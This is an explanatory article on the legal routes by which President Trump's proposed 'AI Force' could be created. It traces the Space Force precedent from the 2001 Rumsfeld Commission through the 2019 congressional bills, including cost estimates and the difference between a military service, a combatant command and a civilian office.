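# The Space Force precedent and the legal path to Trump's proposed "AI Force"

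## What Trump announced in September 2026 and the terms needed to judge it

The AI Force is a proposed United States government body for artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump announced it on 19 September 2026 on Truth Social, his social media platform. He compared it to the United States Space Force, the newest branch of the US armed forces, which was established on 20 December 2019 when he signed an act of Congress. He did not say what kind of body the AI Force would be, and how he could create it depends on that. A new branch of the armed forces requires an act of Congress, but a president can order a new military command or set up many kinds of civilian office without one.

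### The post of 19 September

Trump compared the AI Force to the Space Force in a single sentence. "I am forming the AI Force, much like I did Space Force," he wrote, as quoted in TMZ's *Trump Says He Will Create A.I. Force and Pick Artificial Intelligence Czar* (2026), and he called the Space Force "a tremendous SUCCESS". He then promised to name an "AI 'Czar'" soon. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump establishes 'AI Force' to aid in artificial intelligence development* quotes the one qualification he gave for the job: "Only High IQ individuals need apply!" "Czar" is Washington slang for an official whom a president puts in charge of one subject across several agencies, and the title itself carries no legal powers. David Sacks, an investor, was Trump's czar for AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. Pantazi (2026), in *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"*, reported for the news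 site Axios that the White House had not planned to fill the job again.

Much of the rest of the announcement concerned the AI industry. Trump wrote that the government would "not in any way hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry", according to *Trump says he plans to form AI Force, appoint AI 'Czar'* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily. Instead, the government would "cherish" the industry and watch over it. He thought AI might eventually make up as much as 25 per cent of US gross domestic product. The government would also be "looking for BAD", and could use the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System" to do so.

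That last remark reads as an argument against new regulation, and ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) interpreted it that way. Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, had made a similar argument three days earlier at a Politico conference, where he said that many laws and agencies already cover AI. The administration had used existing powers against the AI developer Anthropic that year, when the Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of the company's most advanced models.

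It is hard to tell what the AI Force would add to those powers. Trump's sentence about it begins with "For this purpose", referring to the search for bad behaviour he had just described. Ma (2026), in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*, an article for Fortune, therefore saw a hint of a law enforcement role. The Jerusalem Post reported that the force would help develop the industry. Both accounts have some support in the text, since Trump promised to help AI companies and to keep watch on them.

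As Pantazi noted, Trump gave few details of what the AI Force would do, what budget it would have or where in the federal government it would sit. He did not name a leader or say whether its members would be soldiers or civilians. The White House did not immediately answer requests for comment from Axios or ABC News.

The announcement came during a public dispute over the dangers of AI. A week earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had agreed. Trump called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president.

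### Services, departments, commands and civilian offices

The Space Force is a military service, meaning a permanent armed force, established by statute, that recruits, trains and equips people. Title 10 of the United States Code, which contains most of the law on the armed forces, lists six services: the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and Coast Guard. Each has its own ranks, senior officer and career system, so someone can join at eighteen and retire from it decades later. Members of the Space Force, called Guardians, provide satellite communications and navigation, among other things, to the rest of the armed forces.

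Only Congress can create a military service. The Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to raise armies, maintain a navy and make the rules that govern them. ABC News reported on the day of the post that another branch of the armed forces would require further action from Congress. Trump describes the creation of the Space Force as his own act. He wrote "I established the United States Space Force" in the White House's *Presidential Message on the Sixth Birthday of the United States Space Force* (2025), and used similar wording in "much like I did Space Force". He asked for the service and signed the bill, but his signature created the service only because both houses had passed the bill.

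A military department is the civilian-led organisation that runs one or more services. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, contains three: the Departments of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. Each has a civilian secretary, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The Department of the Air Force runs the Air Force and the Space Force, and the Department of the Navy runs the Navy and the Marine Corps. Congress also creates military departments, most recently in 1947, when it separated the Air Force from the Army. If Congress created an AI service, it could give the service its own department and secretary or place it inside an existing department, as it did with the Space Force.

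Services prepare people for operations, and combatant commands direct those operations. A combatant command is a joint headquarters with a continuing mission, either in a region of the world or in a field such as transport or space. The services supply its forces, and its commander answers to the secretary of defense and, through him, to the president. US Space Command is the combatant command most easily confused with a service, because its name is so similar to the Space Force's. A satellite operator enlists in the Space Force, which trains her, buys her equipment and decides whether to promote her. When her unit supports a military operation in space, Space Command gives the orders, and it may also be directing soldiers and sailors on the same task.

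Title 10 allows the president to establish combatant commands through the secretary of defense without a new law. Trump ordered the creation of Space Command in December 2018, a year before the Space Force existed. Congress can also require a command by statute, as it did for US Cyber Command. But a president cannot turn a command into a service by renaming it. A command has no authority to enlist anyone, and it would have very few people to direct if the services withdrew theirs.

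Finally, a civilian office is outside the military chain of command. Its staff are civil servants or political appointees, and it may advise the president, coordinate agencies' work or enforce a law. Congress creates some of these offices by statute, usually when it wants them to last or to have their own powers, and presidents create others by executive order or by announcing them. A recent example is the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to the Associated Press report *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026), it will coordinate federal work on AI and report to Trump and his chief of staff.

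A president who sets up an office without Congress can give it authority he already holds, or bring together officials who have their own, but he cannot give it powers that no law provides. For example, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission sits on Clayton's task force. Congress gave the commission the power to sue companies for deceptive practices, and the task force does not gain that power through the chairman's membership.

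### Authorization, appropriation and the annual defence bill

Congress normally creates a government body and funds it in separate laws. An authorization legally allows a body or programme to exist, sets its rules, and often states how much money Congress may later provide. An appropriation provides the money. The Constitution forbids any withdrawal from the Treasury without an appropriation, and this binds the president as well as the departments.

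The main authorizing law for the armed forces is the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA. The House and Senate armed services committees draft it, and Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Among other things, it covers pay, weapons programmes and the organisation of the Department of Defense. It also sets each service's end strength, the number of members Congress authorizes the service to have at the end of the fiscal year. Because the bill passes so reliably, lawmakers add changes to it that might never get a vote of their own. Congress created the Space Force in the NDAA for fiscal year 2020.

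The Pentagon gets its money from a defence appropriations act, not from the NDAA, although the NDAA contains many dollar figures and journalists often call it a spending bill. A different pair of committees writes each act. If Congress used the NDAA to establish an AI service with an end strength of 5,000, the service would exist in law, with a chief and a mission. But it could not pay recruits or rent a building for them until Congress also appropriated money or allowed the Department of Defense to move some from another account.

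The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October, twelve days after Trump's post. If Congress has not finished its appropriations by then, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds agencies at roughly the previous year's rate. These resolutions normally bar the Department of Defense from starting new programmes, so a president who wants a new body quickly has good reason to build it from agencies' existing staff and money.

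### Three readings of "AI Force"

The word "Force" does not show what kind of body Trump had in mind. In December 2025 he launched the US Tech Force, which *Trump's New Tech Force to Consist of 'Elite Corps of Engineers'* (Johnivan, 2025) described as an initiative to speed up the use of AI across federal agencies. Neither the Tech Force nor the Super Intelligence Force is a branch of the armed forces. The post of 19 September fits three kinds of body, some better than others.

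The AI Force could be a military service whose members enlist and make their careers in it. This is the plain meaning of the comparison with the Space Force, and the only version for which the Space Force is a close legal precedent. Congress would have to pass a law to create it and then fund it. But the job Trump described, looking for wrongdoing by private companies with the help of the courts, is work for investigators and prosecutors. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. When creating an AI service, Congress would have to decide whether the same ban applied to it.

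The AI Force could also be a combatant command, a headquarters that directs the military use of AI with people from the existing services. Trump could order one himself, which would fit the words "I am forming" better than a plan that has to wait for Congress. Little else in the post supports this reading, since he wrote about an industry and its misconduct, not military operations. The reading matters mainly because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced, on 30 September, an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and other autonomous systems, and a reader who saw both announcements could easily mistake the command for the promised force.

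The remaining possibility is a civilian body, either a White House office or a unit inside an existing agency. Chen (2026) assumed this in *Now Trump says he's creating an AI Force*, a short article for the technology site Engadget, which called the AI Force an agency that the czar would run. The promise of a czar also suggests a civilian body, because presidents have usually given that label to civilian advisers, while a uniformed chief leads a service and a commander leads a combatant command. The reliance on the justice system suggests the same. The Super Intelligence Force fits the description fairly well, and the headline of Riley (2026), *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, gave Clayton the title Trump had promised. Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence" would explain the change of name. He complained on the day of the post that the term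 was inadequate, and ten days later he signed an executive order to replace it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). If the AI Force is a civilian body, Trump needed no vote in Congress to begin it, and a later president could close it just as easily.

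## From the first space corps proposals to Trump's request to Congress, 2001 to March 2019

Trump first spoke publicly about a Space Force in March 2018, but others had argued for a separate space service long before. In 2001 a commission set up by Congress wrote that the country might eventually need one. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create one, although the Trump administration opposed it. After taking up the idea in 2018, Trump ordered the Department of Defense to start work on it, and the department sent Congress a bill eight months later.

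### The Rumsfeld Commission

Congress created the Commission to Assess United States National Security Space Management and Organization in the NDAA for fiscal year 2000. It is usually called the Rumsfeld Commission, after its chairman, Donald Rumsfeld, who had been secretary of defense in the 1970s. Seven of its thirteen members were retired generals or admirals, including a former chief of staff of the Air Force. Congress asked the commission to weigh the costs and benefits of several arrangements, among them a military department and service devoted to space, a space corps inside the Air Force, and a new assistant secretary of defense for space.

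The *Report of the Commission to Assess United States National Security Space Management* (2001), which the commission's members agreed unanimously after six months of work, argued that the United States depended more and more on satellites, that hostile states could attack them, and that the government was badly organised to deal with this threat. It warned of a "Space Pearl Harbor".

The commission did not recommend a new service, however. It thought a reorganised Air Force was "best suited" to organise, train and equip space forces in the near term. A Space Corps within the Air Force might be appropriate in the "mid term", and a military department for space might be the answer in the longer term. The commission gave no dates for either and did not estimate the cost of any option. Foust (2001), in *Report recommends stronger U.S. defense role in space*, reported the next day that it had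 stopped short of calling for an independent "Space Force". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Space Commission Reports* (2001) suggested that the recommendations could lead to a Space Corps within the decade. Supporters of a space service were still quoting the commission sixteen years later. Its report supports their view that a corps could grow into a department, but it is weak evidence that an expert panel wanted a new service soon.

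The commission's immediate proposals were more modest. Its members wanted Congress to amend Title 10 to give the Air Force a legal duty to prepare forces for operations in space. They also wanted a four-star general to run Air Force Space Command, the part of the Air Force that operated most military satellites, without also having to run a combatant command. They proposed a separate budget category for space so that Congress could see how much the Department of Defense was spending on it.

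Rumsfeld was soon able to act on this advice himself, because President-elect George W. Bush had nominated him as secretary of defense two weeks before the report came out. On 8 May 2001 Rumsfeld sent Congress his official assessment of the report. The department published the assessment in *Secretary Rumsfeld Announces Major National Security Space Management and Organizational Initiative* (2001). Over the next fifteen years the department tried several changes short of a new service. Harrison (2017) describes two of them in *Is Congress Creating a Military Space Corps?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. The department opened a National Security Space Office, which it closed in 2010. It also put one official in charge of coordinating space programmes, a job that later became the "principal DoD space advisor" and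 went to the secretary of the Air Force. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still found responsibility for space scattered across some 60 organisations and wrote that "no one seems to be in charge of space acquisitions".

### The Space Corps bill of 2017

The Congressional Research Service's *Toward the Creation of a U.S. "Space Force"* notes that the House, rather than the Senate or the White House, led the effort to change this. Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican, chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee responsible for military space programmes, and Jim Cooper of Tennessee was its senior Democrat. Rogers argued that the Air Force was putting fighter jets ahead of space, according to Gant News. Harrison reports that he also pointed out that most of the Air Force's budget had recovered since fiscal year 2013 but its space funding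 had not. Many satellite programmes were late and over budget.

When Rogers told a space industry conference in April 2017 that the country needed a Space Corps, people in the audience snickered and made *Star Trek* jokes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Space Corps Question*. Two months later his subcommittee wrote the proposal into the House version of the fiscal 2018 NDAA.

Section 1601 of the House Subcommittee on Strategic Forces' *H.R. 2810—FY18 National Defense Authorization Bill* (2017) would have established a Space Corps within the Department of the Air Force by 1 January 2019. A chief of staff would have led it for a six-year term, reporting to the secretary of the Air Force as the equal of the Air Force's own chief. The Marine Corps has the same relationship with the Navy. The Space Corps chief would also have had a seat on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior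 officers who advise the president and the secretary of defense. The bill left spy satellites with the National Reconnaissance Office, the intelligence agency that runs them, and did not require the Air Force to move any bases.

Michael Turner, an Ohio Republican on the full committee, objected that Congress was moving too fast and said that "at least one of those steps should be a study", Defense Daily reported. Rogers replied that his subcommittee had already worked on the proposal for almost a year, drawing on expert briefings and several government audits, and that further delay would be irresponsible. Cooper supported Rogers and warned that an enemy could leave the country "blinded and deafened" without notice. Mac Thornberry of Texas, who chaired the full committee, thought the Pentagon could not make some of the changes on its own. He compared creating the Space Corps to creating the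 Air Force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The committee kept the proposal in the bill.

The administration opposed the Space Corps. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis took the unusual step of writing to Turner in support of an amendment to remove it, and urged Congress "to reconsider the proposal of a separate service Space Corps", according to The War Zone's *A Primer On The Raging Battle For A New Pentagon Space Corps*. Mattis wanted the services to work together more closely, and thought a separate one would take a "narrower and even parochial approach to space operations". The Washington Examiner's *Space Corps, opposed by Air Force, survives House debate* reported that Heather Wilson, the Air Force secretary, also opposed the plan, complaining that it would add more boxes to the organisation chart and cost money she would rather spend on fighting power. The White House also saw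 no need for another layer of military bureaucracy, AFP reported in *To infinity and beyond?* (2017).

Mattis and Rogers both had reasonable arguments. Satellites are useful mainly because soldiers, sailors and pilots rely on them, which supports Mattis's worry about putting the people who run them in a separate service. But Rogers could answer that the existing arrangement had had sixteen years to improve since the Rumsfeld Commission, and that the Air Force's leaders had an obvious interest in keeping their satellites, staff and budget.

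The House passed the whole defence bill on 14 July 2017 by 344 votes to 81, according to LegiScan's *US HB2810* (2017). Members were also voting on pay, weapons and hundreds of other provisions, so the result does not show how many of them wanted a Space Corps. A proposal that people had laughed at in April got through one chamber of Congress by July as part of a bill that few members were willing to vote down.

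Section 6605 of the Senate's version, in *Title LXVI--Strategic Programs Cyber and Intelligence Matters*, barred the Department of Defense from using any fiscal year 2018 money to establish a new military department or corps, "including a Space Corps". A conference committee, in which members of both chambers negotiate a single text, had to resolve the conflict between this ban and the House's order to create a new service.

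The compromise that the negotiators announced on 8 November 2017 left out the Space Corps, but it was hardly a victory for the Air Force. It made Air Force Space Command the sole authority for organising, training and equipping the Air Force's space forces, and abolished the space adviser's post that Wilson held. It also abolished a new space job on the Air Force staff, which the service had created while arguing that it could reform itself. The negotiators called that job "a hastily-developed half-measure". Congress put the deputy secretary of defense in charge of carrying out the changes, and required him to name someone other than the Air Force secretary to set priorities for space spending. Harrison saw this as a "clear rebuke" of the existing organisation, and thought that a stronger Air Force Space Command could later become the core of an independent service.

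Congress also ordered two studies. The deputy secretary had to review how the department organised its space work and send Congress a final report by 1 August 2018. He also had to hire a research centre without close ties to the Air Force to plan a separate military department for space, a bigger change than the House had voted for. The contract went to the Center for Naval Analyses, where Hoar, Chollet and colleagues (2019) produced the plan. In November, the House approved the final bill by 356 votes to 70 and the Senate approved it by voice vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2018 National Defense Authorization Act*. Trump signed it into law on 12 December 2017, before he had said anything in public about a Space Force.

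### The order of 18 June 2018

Trump raised the idea on 13 March 2018, in a speech to Marines at the Miramar air station in California. He told them that wars would happen in space, as they did on land, in the air and at sea, and that the country might need a "Space Force". He said he had not been serious at first, but then decided it was a great idea. On 1 May he said "we're actually thinking of a sixth" branch, in addition to the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Coast Guard. Air Force leaders had spent the previous year arguing against a separate space service. Air Force Times reported that after Trump's remarks they softened their tone to avoid contradicting him.

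Trump gave the order on 18 June at a White House meeting of the National Space Council, which coordinates space policy across the government. He said he was directing the Department of Defense "to immediately begin the process necessary to establish a Space Force", and that the country would have an Air Force and a Space Force, "separate but equal". He then asked General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to carry out the assignment, and Dunford replied, "We got you."

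At the same meeting, Trump signed a document that reporters in the room understood to be an order establishing the Space Force. But the text the White House released later that day contained nothing about a new branch of the armed forces. It was Space Policy Directive-3, which dealt with tracking satellites and preventing collisions between them. Air Force Times reported that this left it unclear whether the president had given the military any formal instruction.

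Members of Congress responded the same day. "Establishing a service branch requires congressional action," said Turner, who had opposed the Space Corps the year before. He wanted to wait for the report Congress had ordered, because nobody yet knew what a Space Force would do, who would join it or how much it would cost. Senator Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, wrote on Twitter that Trump could not create the service without Congress and that this was the wrong time to break up the Air Force. Rogers welcomed the order.

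Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, told Air Force Times that Trump could order a study and a proposal for a new branch, but that only Congress could establish it and create the senior posts to lead it. Harrison thought the order would in practice make the Department of Defense plan and prepare. A few people on Capitol Hill told the same reporters that Trump had the authority to create the branch and that Congress would only need to settle its funding and missions. Nobody in the administration defended that view for long, and within two months the department had rejected it in writing.

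Trump's September 2026 post about the AI Force resembles this meeting more than any later event in the Space Force's history. Both times, he announced a new body before anyone had published a document describing it. But in June 2018, unlike in 2026, the department already had a report due to Congress in six weeks, and the House had passed detailed text for a similar service.

### The Pentagon's plan and Pence's speech

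The Department of Defense's *Final Report on Organizational and Management Structure* (2018) came out on 9 August, eight days after the deadline. The department had written it to answer the previous year's law, but it now also had to serve as the plan for Trump's order. "Establishing a sixth branch of the Armed Forces requires Congressional action," the department wrote. It therefore divided the work into two phases, one using powers it already had and one requiring a new law.

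For the first phase, the department promised three new organisations. The first was a Space Development Agency, which would use commercial technology to buy large numbers of satellites faster and more cheaply. Patrick Shanahan, by then acting defense secretary, established it in March 2019, months before Congress had decided anything about a Space Force. The second was a new Space Command to direct operations. The third was a "Space Operations Force" of specialists from all the services, whom the department would manage as a single community, much as it manages special operations troops. These specialists would have stayed in their own services, which would have continued to pay and promote them until Congress created the Space Force.

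The department also started planning the recruiting, legal, medical, financial and personnel functions that a service needs. Many of these would require changes to Title 10, so they depended on the second phase, in which Congress would combine the pieces into a new branch. The department promised to send Congress a bill with the president's budget for fiscal year 2020, so that lawmakers could include the bill in that year's NDAA.

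Vice President Mike Pence presented the plan in a speech at the Pentagon on the same day. He said the administration wanted the Space Force to exist by 2020 and acknowledged that Congress would have to act. Pence spoke of a new department for space, which meant a fourth military department. But the Defense Department's report described only a sixth branch of the armed forces, without settling which secretary would run it. Trump had left the same question open in June when he used the phrase "separate but equal."

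### Estimates of the cost

Pence also called on Congress to invest another $8 billion in "space security systems" over five years. The money was to improve the country's defences in space, and most of those improvements would have been useful whether or not a new service operated them. News reports nevertheless often presented the $8 billion as the cost of the Space Force.

Wilson made the first public estimate of the cost of the organisation itself. In a memo of 14 September 2018, she put it at $3.3 billion in the first year and $12.9 billion over five years, according to an Associated Press report summarised in *US Air Force Analysis* (2019), a news digest from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. She assumed a separate military department with a civilian secretary and an under secretary. Her estimate also included the new Space Command, which the administration intended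 to set up in any case.

Harrison had predicted a much lower cost. On the day of Trump's order, he wrote that the military already had space forces and would mainly be "reorganizing them under a single chain of command", with some extra overhead that did not have to be huge. In a November 2018 estimate for CSIS, he put the additional costs over five years at $1.5 billion for a corps inside the Department of the Air Force and $2.7 billion for a large service with its own department.

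When the Department of Defense sent Congress the bill, it requested $72.4 million for fiscal year 2020, enough to open a headquarters with about 200 people, according to a Pentagon fact sheet of 1 March 2019. It estimated that the extra cost would rise to about $500 million a year once the service was complete and total less than $2 billion over the first five years. Courthouse News reported $2 billion a year, which is several times too high.

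| Source and date | Cost over five years | What the figure covered |
|---|---|---|
| Pence, August 2018 | $8 billion | Additional investment in space systems |
| Wilson, September 2018 | $12.9 billion | A separate military department, and Space Command |
| Harrison, November 2018 | $1.5 billion to $2.7 billion | Additional overhead, for services of different sizes |
| Department of Defense, March 2019 | Less than $2 billion | Additional cost of a service inside the Department of the Air Force |

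The figures differ mostly because people counted different things. Pence's figure was usually included in the comparison but should not have been. The department's 2019 figure is low partly because it left out all existing military spending on space. About 95 per cent of the Space Force's budget would come from money and staff transferred from other services. If the remaining 5 per cent was the extra $500 million, the full budget would be around $10 billion a year.

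Wilson's figure is harder to explain. It included a separate department, which costs more than a service that shares the Air Force's lawyers, recruiters and hospitals, but Harrison's highest estimate included one too and was about a fifth of hers. Part of the gap came from Space Command and part from the number of new staff she assumed. Wilson had opposed a space service the year before, so she had a reason to make it look expensive. Harrison had no budget to protect, and the department ended up close to his range, so his estimate seems the better guide to the added cost of reorganising existing units. None of these figures would apply to a service that had to buy most of its equipment and recruit most of its people.

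### Space Command returns

While Congress waited for the Space Force bill, Trump re-established Space Command. The United States had a combatant command for space from 1985 until 2002, when the Department of Defense closed it and gave its work to Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear weapons. The Rumsfeld Commission had assumed that the space command would continue to exist.

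Several of the people who wanted a space service also wanted to restore Space Command. Section 1602 of the House's 2017 bill would have created a Space Command under Strategic Command, with a Senate-confirmed four-star commander. The final law dropped both this provision and the Space Corps. Trump signed the NDAA for fiscal year 2019 in August 2018, two months after his Space Force announcement. According to a report quoted in Behind the Black's *Congress nixes Space Force for now*, that law required a Space Command within Strategic Command but left out the Space Force.

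The Department of Defense instead recommended in its August report that Trump create a full combatant command by the end of 2018, and he did so in a memorandum on 18 December. This meant that the commander answered directly to the secretary of defense rather than to the head of Strategic Command. Trump needed no new law to set up the command, because he could do it by revising the Unified Command Plan, the document in which the president assigns missions and regions to the combatant commands.

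Space Command began work on 29 August 2019, eight months after Trump signed the memorandum ordering its creation. Its commander was General John Raymond, an Air Force officer whom the Senate had confirmed in June. He also continued to run Air Force Space Command, as the department had proposed a year earlier. The Space Force did not yet exist, so Space Command started with people who already belonged to the Air Force, Army, Navy and Marine Corps.

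### Space Policy Directive-4 and the draft bill

Trump put his order for a Space Force in writing on 19 February 2019, eight months after giving it aloud. In Space Policy Directive-4, the White House's *Establishment of the United States Space Force*, he told the secretary of defense to draft a bill to create the service. The secretary was to submit the draft through the Office of Management and Budget, which checks the administration's proposals before they go to Congress, and to prepare a budget request to go with it.

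Despite its title, the directive did not itself create anything. Specialists described it in conflicting ways. CSIS's *How Does Space Policy Directive-4 Reorganize U.S. Military Space Operations?* answers "Yes" to the question of whether a Space Force was being created, then explains that the directive called for a legislative proposal. SpacePolicyOnline's *Text of Space Policy Directive-4 (SPD-4)* more accurately says that the directive "does not create the Space Force" and that Congress would have to act. Trump likewise referred throughout the directive to a "proposed" service and to what the bill would do "if enacted".

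In the directive, Trump also settled the question that he and Pence had left open. The Space Force would be a new branch of the armed forces, but Congress would "initially" place it within the Department of the Air Force. A four-star chief of staff would lead it and sit on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a new civilian under secretary for space would supervise it on behalf of the Air Force secretary. Trump still wanted a Department of the Space Force eventually, and he told the secretary of defense to review periodically when to ask Congress for one. He excluded NASA, the National Reconnaissance Office and other non-military organisations from the new service. He dealt with Space Command in a separate section.

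*Trump authorises steps towards creating 'space force'*, Host's article for the defence publisher Janes, described the proposed Space Force as closer to a corps, like the Marines. Host also wrote that it would sit within the Air Force. This is a common mistake, because the chief of the Space Force would take orders from the civilian secretary, not from the Air Force's senior general.

The draft bill reached Congress on 27 February, and the department published it on 1 March. The key sentence in *Title XVII—Space Force* would have established the new service "as an armed force within the Department of the Air Force". Creating a service also involves many other legal changes. The bill would have added a chapter to Title 10 setting out the service's functions, its headquarters staff and the duties of its chief, who would serve for four years after Senate confirmation. It would also have amended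 eight other titles of the United States Code, including those on military pay and veterans' benefits, which name each service individually, so a new one does not qualify automatically. Other provisions would have let the secretary of defense hire civilians for the Space Force outside the normal civil service rules and set their pay.

According to the *United States Space Force Strategic Overview* (2019), the department expected to staff the new service mostly with people from the existing services, and it wanted the power to transfer them without their consent if necessary. Those transferred would keep their rank, pay and progress towards retirement. About 15,000 military and civilian staff would eventually transfer, according to *Space Force FAQ*. The department did not ask for a separate military academy because it planned to recruit some officers from the other services' academies.

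The department said it wanted to start the Space Force inside the Department of the Air Force because the new service needed time to mature. It argued in the overview that waiting would "set the conditions for a smooth transition" to a separate department later. It stressed that the Space Force would share the Air Force's existing facilities and support staff wherever it could, which kept down the cost and the number of new officials. This partly answered the complaints about expense and bureaucracy that Wilson and the White House had made against the Space Corps in 2017.

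Politics probably mattered as well. The Senate had voted in 2017 to forbid any new corps, and Democrats had won control of the House in November 2018, so the bill would need support from both parties. The House had accepted a service inside the Department of the Air Force in 2017, with Cooper as a Democratic sponsor, but neither chamber had voted to create a separate department for space. A bill that followed the House's 2017 model therefore had a better chance than one that matched Pence's speech.

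The draft bill closely resembled the one the administration had opposed less than two years earlier. Both put the space service under the secretary of the Air Force and gave its chief a seat on the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The main changes were the name, from Space Corps to Space Force, and the addition of an under secretary and the promise of a department later. The Space Force could still be called "separate but equal", since it would be a distinct service whose chief had the same standing as the other service chiefs. But the two services would share a secretary, who would decide how to divide money and support staff between them. In *It's Time for Congress to Establish the Space Force*, the White House called the proposal "the first step toward creating a new, separate military department for space" and asked Congress to pass it that year.

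## How Congress created the Space Force, March to December 2019

Congress passed a law creating the Space Force less than ten months after receiving the administration's bill, but it rewrote much of the bill first. The Senate and the House each wrote a version that gave the service less independence than Trump had asked for. In December they agreed on a text that made the Space Force a separate armed force but gave it no new military positions, no under secretary and no units from the Army or Navy.

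### What a space service would add to the budget

The administration's bill included little information about the size of the Space Force's staff. James Inhofe, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, its senior Democrat, asked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) for a report on the cost, according to the Association of Defense Communities (2019).

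The Congressional Budget Office's *The Personnel Requirements and Costs of New Military Space Organizations* (May 2019) covers five kinds of organisation. The figures below are what each would add to existing spending, in 2020 dollars.

| Organisation | New positions | Added cost per year | One-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military department with its own service | 5,400 to 7,800 | $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion | $1.4 billion to $3.2 billion |
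| Service inside the Department of the Air Force | 4,100 to 6,800 | $820 million to $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion to $3.0 billion |
| Combatant command | 400 to 600 | $80 million to $120 million | $520 million to $1.1 billion |
| Development and acquisition agency | 1,200 to 2,300 | $240 million to $460 million | $220 million to $560 million |
| Policy office | 40 to 300 | $10 million to $60 million | Less than $10 million |

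The administration wanted a service, a combatant command and an acquisition agency. The CBO estimated that the three would add $1.1 billion to $1.9 billion a year in costs once complete, plus $1.8 billion to $4.7 billion to set up. For fiscal year 2020, the administration had requested $306 million and 827 positions to start all three, including $72.4 million for the Space Force.

The CBO counted about 22,900 full-time positions that already carried out or supported military space work. It assumed that these would move to the new service at no extra cost, because the Department of Defense was already paying for them. It then estimated how many people the service would need for overhead and management. For example, the chief's office would need 100 to 150, the headquarters 1,000 to 2,600, and recruiting and training about 2,000. Another 500 to 1,000 would represent the service at the ten combatant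 commands. The CBO multiplied this overhead total by $198,600, the Air Force's average annual cost for a full-time position.

Some of this overhead hardly depends on the size of the service. The CBO found that the Marine Corps had about as many headquarters staff as the Navy or the Air Force, though it was roughly a third their size. A small service therefore tends to spend a larger share of its budget on administration.

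Most of the one-time cost was for buildings. The CBO also estimated about $200 million for designing and stocking uniforms, and up to $140 million for bonuses of around $10,000 each to persuade people to transfer.

These estimates are probably at the low end of the possible costs, as the CBO noted. The CBO left out the cost of any new satellites, weapons or missions. It also assumed that the Army, Navy and Air Force would not refill the positions they gave up, and that the intelligence agencies would keep their own space systems.

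The CBO's lowest figure for a service was well above the Pentagon's estimate of about $500 million a year. Its figures also make Heather Wilson's 2018 estimate of $12.9 billion over five years, for a separate department and Space Command, look less inflated. At the CBO's rates, five full years of those two organisations would cost between $7.7 billion and $12.6 billion, including one-time costs, though a gradual start would cost less. Harrison's highest estimate, $2.7 billion for a department alone, is far below the CBO's range. On 26 June the CBO put the cost of setting up a Space Corps at $3.6 billion, including $2.3 billion in recurring personnel costs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBO Sets Space Corps Estimate at $3.6 Billion*.

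### The Senate and House versions

The administration's bill, *Title XVII—Space Force*, would have given the secretary of defense unusually broad powers for five years, which he could extend by two. He could have moved people, equipment and whole organisations into the Space Force from anywhere in the department, along with unspent money, at his "sole and exclusive discretion". Troops and civilians assigned to the Space Force would not have counted against the legal limits on the size of the Air Force's staff. The secretary could also have dismissed civilian employees with no right of appeal outside the department.

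CSIS defence analyst Kaitlyn Johnson thought lawmakers could see such a bill as a "blank check". She suggested in CSIS's *Space Force or Space Corps?* that this was why the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote a much more detailed text and asked for several reports. In Breaking Defense's *Congress Gives Trump Rump Space Force* (2019), an unnamed supporter of the Space Force complained that the department had done a "poor job" of explaining how it would choose and move people.

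House appropriators were cautious too. In May they offered $15 million, about a fifth of the request, according to Roll Call's *Space Force gets cautious OK in House defense spending bill* (2019). The House later approved that sum, but only to "study and refine plans" for a possible Space Force.

The bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2019) sent to the full Senate on 11 June kept the name Space Force and authorized all the money Trump had requested. But a commander would have led the organization, and for the first year would have reported through the Air Force's chief of staff and attended meetings of the Joint Chiefs only when the chairman asked. The committee allowed no additional troops or civilian staff, and wanted to stop the Air Force from spending any of its fiscal 2020 space money until the secretary of the Air Force had briefed Congress on the service's plans.

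The committee's wording left it unclear whether the Space Force would be a new service. The bill would have renamed Air Force Space Command and added this sentence to Title 10: "There is in the Air Force the United States Space Force." The administration's draft had called the Space Force an armed force and placed it in the *Department* of the Air Force, not in the Air Force itself. "The Senate proposal never actually establishes a separate service," Johnson told Breaking Defense (2019). She thought a later administration could reduce the Space Force to a new name for Air Force Space Command.

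Johnson accepted in her CSIS analysis that the committee had "clearly implied" a new service. After the first year, for example, the commander would have reported directly to the secretary of the Air Force and joined the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But an armed force exists only by statute, so it was risky to leave the new service implied.

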